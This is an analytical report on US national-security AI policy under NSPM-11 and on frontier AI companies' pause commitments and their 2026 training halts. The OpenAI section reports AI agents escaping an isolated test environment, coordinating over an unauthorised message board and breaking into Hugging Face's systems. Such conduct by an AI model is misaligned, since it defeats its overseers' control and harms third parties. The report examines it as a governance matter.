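On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the 2024 framework, which was issued to carry out NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption through undue bureaucracy. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and to give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".

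The memorandum has a safety standard of its own. Agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable:

- A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones that its designers did not intend.
- A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape towards a set of objectives.
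- A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct.

This standard is broader than the minimum practices of 2024 because it applies to every system an agency adopts, not only to high-impact uses. Its last two terms match Bailey's concerns about alignment and control, though it omits explainability. On a strict reading, an agency would have to reject any system that failed on one of the four terms. But the memorandum sets no required level of performance for these terms and does not name anyone who can reject a system on these grounds.

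The four qualities also don't cover every danger. A flaw-finding tool could be perfectly reliable and controllable and still enable a devastating attack if someone stole it. The 2024 framework required agencies to compare a system's expected benefits with its potential risks, but the public text of NSPM-11 contains no such requirement.

NSPM-11 also removes a possible veto by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which the agencies' missions depend. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must order the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Many observers connect this rule to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

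The case for this ban is that a unit could lose lives if its targeting or translation system were shut off during an operation, and an enemy who broke into the vendor's network could use the same off switch. The drawback is that the vendor may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. If a company learned that its model had begun to mistake ambulances for military vehicles, it could warn the agency but could not suspend the model itself, even if the agency disagreed or was slow to respond.

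Agencies may also grant waivers under NSPM-11, again for up to a year. These let an agency keep working with a company whose contract it would otherwise have to end, whereas the 2024 waivers let an agency skip a safety practice.

Under NSPM-11, commanders, directors and heads of agencies are responsible for using AI lawfully. The memorandum forbids them to use it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds them accountable at every level of command. An officer who decides to use a system therefore cannot blame a review board for the result. But the same officer may want the system for a mission, and the memorandum does not require a review by anyone outside the chain of command.

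### Reactions to NSPM-11

Some supporters of the memorandum favour stronger rules for AI. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written by Rocco for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the memorandum's plans to update military AI policy and recruit technical experts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. By contrast, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

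The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published more detailed assessments by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum treats both speed and safeguards as requirements. The government depends on models that it did not build, and Nguyen thinks it is right to develop its own means of testing them, though a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. He also finds that the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress may decide which uses are acceptable. He wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law.

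Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change between the two presidents' policies. Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and identifiable people to answer for how they use it. Horowitz has doubts about implementation, because accountability works only if the people in charge respect limits on their power, and he questions whether this White House does.

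Horowitz is right that the aims have continued, but that continuity does not extend to the decision to refuse a system. Before June 2026, agencies were under written instructions not to use a high-impact system if its benefits did not outweigh its risks. Nothing made public since then has clearly replaced those instructions.

### What has followed

NSPM-11 required a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It also required standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks within 120 days, by 3 October. As of early December, none of these documents appears to be public.

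Officials may still have met the deadlines. White House officials review the testing methods before any publication, and parts of them may be classified. The annex is secret, as was the one to NSM-25. The public record contains no capability threshold or flat prohibition on building certain systems, but either annex could contain one.

The governance policy could restore some of the 2024 framework's requirements. NSPM-11 requires the policy to follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate, and those rules, like the 2024 framework, distinguish high-impact uses of AI from other uses.

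Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the weapons directive, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 2023 version requires designs that let the people in charge of autonomous weapons apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war and the relevant safety rules, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of human judgement open, so the phrase does not by itself rule out any particular weapon.

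NSPM-11 now requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration will use the update to weaken safety procedures and reduce human involvement. Congress may set its own limits, and a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

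### What remains of Directive 505

Directive 505 seems to remain formally in force after NSPM-11. ODNI still listed it after June 2026, and a list kept by the FAS, a research group that tracks government secrecy, does not show it as rescinded. The directive also draws its authority from the National Security Act and other laws, not only from NSM-25, so its rules on approval, registration, audits and waiver reporting could still apply.

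The directive's rules on risk are in a worse position. They require agencies to assess the impact of AI in line with NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, and take their minimum practices and prohibited uses from both. Trump has rescinded NSM-25 and almost certainly the framework. An agency could still issue a waiver, but it is unclear which practices it would be waiving. This uncertainty may be temporary, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies to match the new guidance once it appears.

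The U.S. Intelligence Community's public web pages add to the confusion. A page that once listed the 2024 framework under the heading *AI Ethics* is now titled *SI Ethics*, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so someone probably edited the page after the rescission and left the framework on it. Staff who consult the page might reasonably think that the framework still applies, although a web page cannot put a rescinded policy back into force.

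ODNI was already working on new rules before NSPM-11. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards. In a summary that CyberScoop quoted, ODNI said they were meant to "accelerate AI adoption for cybersecurity and other critical technology".

Congress has written some duties into law, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the text as amended in December 2025. The Director of National Intelligence must keep AI policies consistent with the 2020 ethics principles or their successors, and must set conditions for retraining or retiring models that perform badly. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set standards for testing models in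 proportion to their risk. The law does not specify a result that would bar an agency from building or using a model, and one of its stated aims is to speed up adoption.

Congress has been stricter with one product, the app made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2025 it ordered standards that require agencies to remove the app from their national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research. The ban doesn't affect what agencies may build themselves.

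Individual departments can also change their own rules. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive, which covers its intelligence offices. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that officials may order the retirement of AI uses that break the rules. But the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including a prohibition, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Before June 2026 the officer presumably could not have waived the 2024 framework's nine prohibitions for the department's national security systems, because they would have counted as government-wide policy.

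## AI companies' promises to stop

Several AI companies have adopted if-then policies that set capability thresholds for stopping work on a model, which the public rules for US intelligence agencies did not do. If a model reaches a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready, the company stops until they are. People can accept such a rule even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who expects a model to design a new virus next year and someone who thinks that is decades away can both agree that a company should stop if a model gains that ability before the safeguards are ready.

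Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made an explicit promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels US laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as an attack that killed thousands of people. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

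Each level required some safeguards before Anthropic trained a model of that level, mainly security against theft of the weights. It required others before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model, such as trials in which experts tried to misuse it.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it called this promise perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally".

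If a test gave a warning during training and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate, with three possible results:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
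- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

To get the warning in time, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computation that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the tests give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but its next test would come at 396, still well short of 600.

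The sixfold margin was only as reliable as Anthropic's knowledge of how ability grows with computation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin. It dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support one.

The 2023 policy gave little weight to what competitors did. Anthropic measured a model's danger against tools such as search engines and textbooks, and left other companies' models out of the comparison. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it.

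The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its log records no pauses in the 29 months the promise lasted.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring it.

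Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For example, it recommends that a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon should have a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic aims to meet its recommendations for the industry, but now states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

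Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports in place of its promise to stop. The roadmap lists goals for safety work, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an in-house method of defeating its own filters at least as effectively as the outside hackers it pays to attack them. Anthropic met that goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Such a goal can speed up safety work, but missing it would not oblige the company to stop training.

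Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the residual risk of its models and explaining whether the benefits justify it. This is the cost-benefit approach described at the start, with no fixed limit on the risk. The company must also say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in some circumstances, but only for models it calls "highly capable". These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, the threshold is the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

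| Anthropic's situation with a highly capable model | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match or exceed theirs |
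| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and may not have contained the risk | None |

Even with a clear lead, Anthropic's duty to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If its safeguards needed two years of work and its lead lasted one, it could resume with the work half done. The duties also depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, who keep such information secret. When the evidence is unclear, the policy relies on Anthropic's best judgement, so in practice whoever wants a delay must prove the case for it.

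In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any other situation. In the current text, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which allows a pause but does not require one.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Two people make most of the decisions. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member who carries out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" on any resulting development or deployment plans. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of the directors. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

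The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the comparison with competitors' models. But the responsible scaling officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, presumably including whether a decision relies on that comparison heavily enough to need both approvals.

That officer also proposes changes to the policy and approves decisions on particular models, a concentration of roles similar to that of agency AI officers under the 2024 framework. There are some checks. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board. The trust can ask for an outside review, and Anthropic must arrange one even without a request if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information needed to judge the risk.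 The reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot stop a model.

The board must approve changes to the policy itself, and it must consult the trust but does not need its consent. The procedure was the same in 2023, so Anthropic could always have removed its promise to stop before having to keep it. It made a smaller change of this kind in May 2025, when it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on theft by a few employees. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

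### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company responds to a warning by drawing up a plan, which may include pausing deployment or further development if the available safeguards might not be enough. The first version, from May 2024, was a little firmer. The company would either pause work or take extra precautions, such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a critical level without suitable security.

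Before a model at a critical level can be generally released, a Google governance body must also find its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind had already warned that it might not adopt its safeguards if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had the bluntest rule, which was to stop developing any model that reached the critical level of risk. A model was at this level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk enough for the planned use. The framework also had two lower levels. Meta would not release a high-risk model, one that gave significant help with such an attack, but its researchers could keep working to make the model safer. Meta could release a moderate-risk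 model with suitable safeguards.

Meta issued a new framework in 2026, so the company would not necessarily do now what it promised in its 2025 rule.

### One model under three companies' policies

A hypothetical model is halfway through training. It can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen, which no earlier tool could do. Testers get past its filters within a day, and a criminal gang could probably steal its weights. The model cannot yet replace AI researchers. A competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind.

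| Policy | What the company would have to do | Could the company amend the rule first? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training until the weights are secure, and let nobody use the model until experts fail to misuse it | Yes, with the board's approval after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and report on the risk, with no duty to stop training | Yes, by the same procedure |
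| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make a response plan, which may or may not include a halt | Yes, by revising its own framework |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk enough, or otherwise withhold the model and improve the safeguards | Yes, by revising its own framework |

Anthropic's current policy would probably still delay the release, because the company plans to keep its filters at least as robust as earlier ones. But training could continue while the weights were easy to steal, which the 2023 policy was meant to prevent.

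Under Meta's rule, a model's risk rating could fall from critical to high without any change in the model. Once a competitor's model had the same ability, Meta's would no longer "uniquely" enable an attack, and development could restart. Anthropic's 2023 policy prevented this by leaving competitors' models out of the comparison.

Now suppose the model can also replace Anthropic's researchers, which makes it highly capable. The current policy still requires no delay, because the competitor is only three months behind and has not contained the risk. If the nearest competitor were 18 months behind, Anthropic would have to stop until it had a strong argument for safety or its lead had shrunk. Anthropic therefore has no duty to stop in a close race against careless competitors, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

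### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society comes from all developers together. It argues in the policy that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns.

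In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

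A careful company that stays in the race lowers the overall risk only if it reduces its competitor's risk by more than it adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the careful company's model, with its safeguards unfinished, has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless competitor's model has a 5% chance. If the careful company stays, its example and research reduce the competitor's risk to 4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. If the careful company drops out, the chance is 5%, so dropping out is safer.

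If the careful company finished its safeguards, its own risk might be only 0.5%. Staying in the race would then bring the total risk to about 4.5%, which is lower than if it dropped out. So the argument for staying is strongest for a company whose model is already fairly safe and weakest for one whose safeguards are not ready, and the 2023 promise required a pause only in the second case. Anthropic could reply that the competitor would become more dangerous without it. If dropping out raised the competitor's risk from 5% to 6%, staying would be slightly safer even with unfinished safeguards.

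A company can also pause briefly without dropping out. One with a six-month lead could spend three months on safeguards, still be ahead, and keep most of its influence.

A company that leads the race pushes its competitors to move faster. Amodei acknowledges this drawback but believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less convinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he sees little gain in others copying them if they also copy its speed.

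Anthropic may have weakened the example it set by withdrawing its promise to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the original policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should promise to stop if Anthropic cannot keep such a promise. He thinks people relied on the promise and that breaking it made later agreements between companies harder. He does credit Anthropic with announcing the change openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments at all.

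### Objections from outside and inside the companies

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

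The statement challenges Anthropic's assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. If that lead brings self-improving AI closer, Anthropic could raise the total risk even if its own models are safer than anyone else's. The signatures are not evidence that this is happening, and the signers had varied motives, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. But some people who know the company well share the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards self-improving AI.

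On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

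OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic is right about internal use, as METR's examples of harm before release show. But that risk is a reason to halt earlier, during training, and Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general duty to do so. The employees' doubts are hard to weigh without knowing how many people hold them or what the tests found. They still matter, because these employees have seen models that outsiders cannot examine, and neither reply disputed that the models were dangerous.

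### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced a halt of its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the weights. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

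The delay shows that a leading company can hold back without an agreement with its competitors. Amodei can also extend the delay if progress is too slow. But no stopping criterion required it, and Anthropic has not published a test that the next model must pass before training begins. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

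Outsiders cannot easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company had told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The post takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also that the November announcement was not entirely new.

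Investors also did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise. This is weak evidence against the claim that a company would be ruined if it stopped while others continued, because the delay lasted only six weeks and Anthropic kept selling its existing products.

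Anthropic is also testing a rule with a definite trigger. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes this as a first step towards slowing AI's self-improvement. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work counts. The wait lasts two weeks whatever the tests show, so it gives people time to find a danger but doesn't oblige them to act on it. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

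### Attempts to stop together

If fear of competitors keeps a company from stopping, an agreement to stop together should remove that obstacle. It would also replace several separate decisions to proceed with a joint one, which reduces the unilateralist's curse. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed in mid-2026 that the leading laboratories find a way to slow or pause the training of frontier models together, to gain time for alignment work. The pledge would bind each company only if the others joined. Tech Trenches objected that the companies would never have to keep such a pledge, because one of them would always hold out.

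That objection is strong if one company's refusal to stop frees all the others from their duty to stop. A workable agreement might bind only the companies close to the frontier and let them resume training if someone outside the agreement caught up. The companies would also need a way to check that the others had stopped, since one that secretly kept training would gain the most from the others' pause.

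In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan, which The Indian Express describes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they could verify what it was doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too.

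Competition law makes the second step difficult. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and a joint pause in training could look like such an agreement. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies did not need one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The two companies may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share test methods without much legal risk, but Amodei has said that some ways of limiting the pace of development would need government support. President Trump has attacked both companies' efforts to slow development.

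The most concrete plan is for a joint standards body. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* traces the companies' talks about it to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body that would test advanced models before deployment, with industry funding, independent experts on staff and government oversight. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under a federal regulator.

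Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its planned name and confirms that FINRA is still the model. But FINRA is backed by a federal regulator, and a broker cannot leave it and keep trading with the public. If the new body is purely voluntary, a company that dislikes a ruling could resign and continue training.

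Common standards could still make it easier for companies to be cautious. OpenAI, which says its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, wants them so that companies that spend longer on testing do not fall behind. But the standards would protect a careful company only from competitors that accepted them, and Meta might not. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body.

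CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects that the plan amounts to a cartel. The three largest developers could write rules that only they can afford to follow, or approve one another's models too readily. Hassabis's original proposal offered some protection against this through government oversight and independent staff. The companies have not said publicly whether their version could stop a member's model.

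## OpenAI's halts in 2026

Anthropic had never paused under its promise to stop when it gave the promise up. OpenAI kept a similar rule, and in August 2026 it concluded that its model Astra might have reached the level at which the rule applied. The company paused some of the work on Astra and held back its largest training run. In September it halted training of its most capable models and decided not to release one that was already finished.

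### High and Critical capability

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose first version dates from December 2023. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that makes AI research move faster than people can oversee. It applies only to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

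Each danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model is Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

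| Level | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls, for instance against theft of the model | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while work continues | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

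The rule for Critical models is easier to satisfy than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI writes the specification that ends the halt, and it attaches no probability to "sufficiently minimize". One manager could therefore accept a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 while another insisted on 1 in 1 million, and both would be following the framework.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced its August measures.

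In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but the update was not ready in time for Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the rewriting was still under way in August 2026. No finished replacement appears to be public, so the April 2025 version still seems to be current. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals with the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It mainly covers models OpenAI has already released, so it has little bearing on whether to stop training a model.

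### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI says the leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

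Under the framework, the board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions and order different ones, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But if the advisory group finds a model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the project continues unless the board intervenes. The framework does not expressly require anyone to refer the disagreement to the board.

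Changes to the framework follow the same process. The advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, so the person the thresholds are meant to restrain can also change them unless the board objects.

### The August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how AI agents used weaknesses in shared research systems to escape their isolated test environment, communicated through unauthorised channels, and entered Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated the breach, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

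In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any task that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed them to run code again under restrictions, then decided case by case which tasks could resume.

Astra was not involved in the breach, but OpenAI soon had another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that early tests of Astra could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown, and quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

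OpenAI disclosed two larger halts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, which makes it better at long, independent work but can also teach it to cheat. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and safety research was the first work to move into the new, more secure environments.

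The exact start date of the two-week pause is unclear. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face breach, and the Associated Press dates the company's first halt to July. If that halt was the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped the training before it had evidence that Astra might be Critical, and did so only because of the breach.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it with the words "We have paused some frontier RL training", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes such decisions, but OpenAI did not disclose what the advisory group recommended or whether the board's committee was involved.

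Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that teams could not resume until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But on the day OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, Altman wrote in a post that the extra time needed to release it safely was "hopefully not too long" (quoted in Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

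The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The formal finding did not itself cause a halt, because OpenAI had already stopped, strengthened its safeguards and largely resumed.

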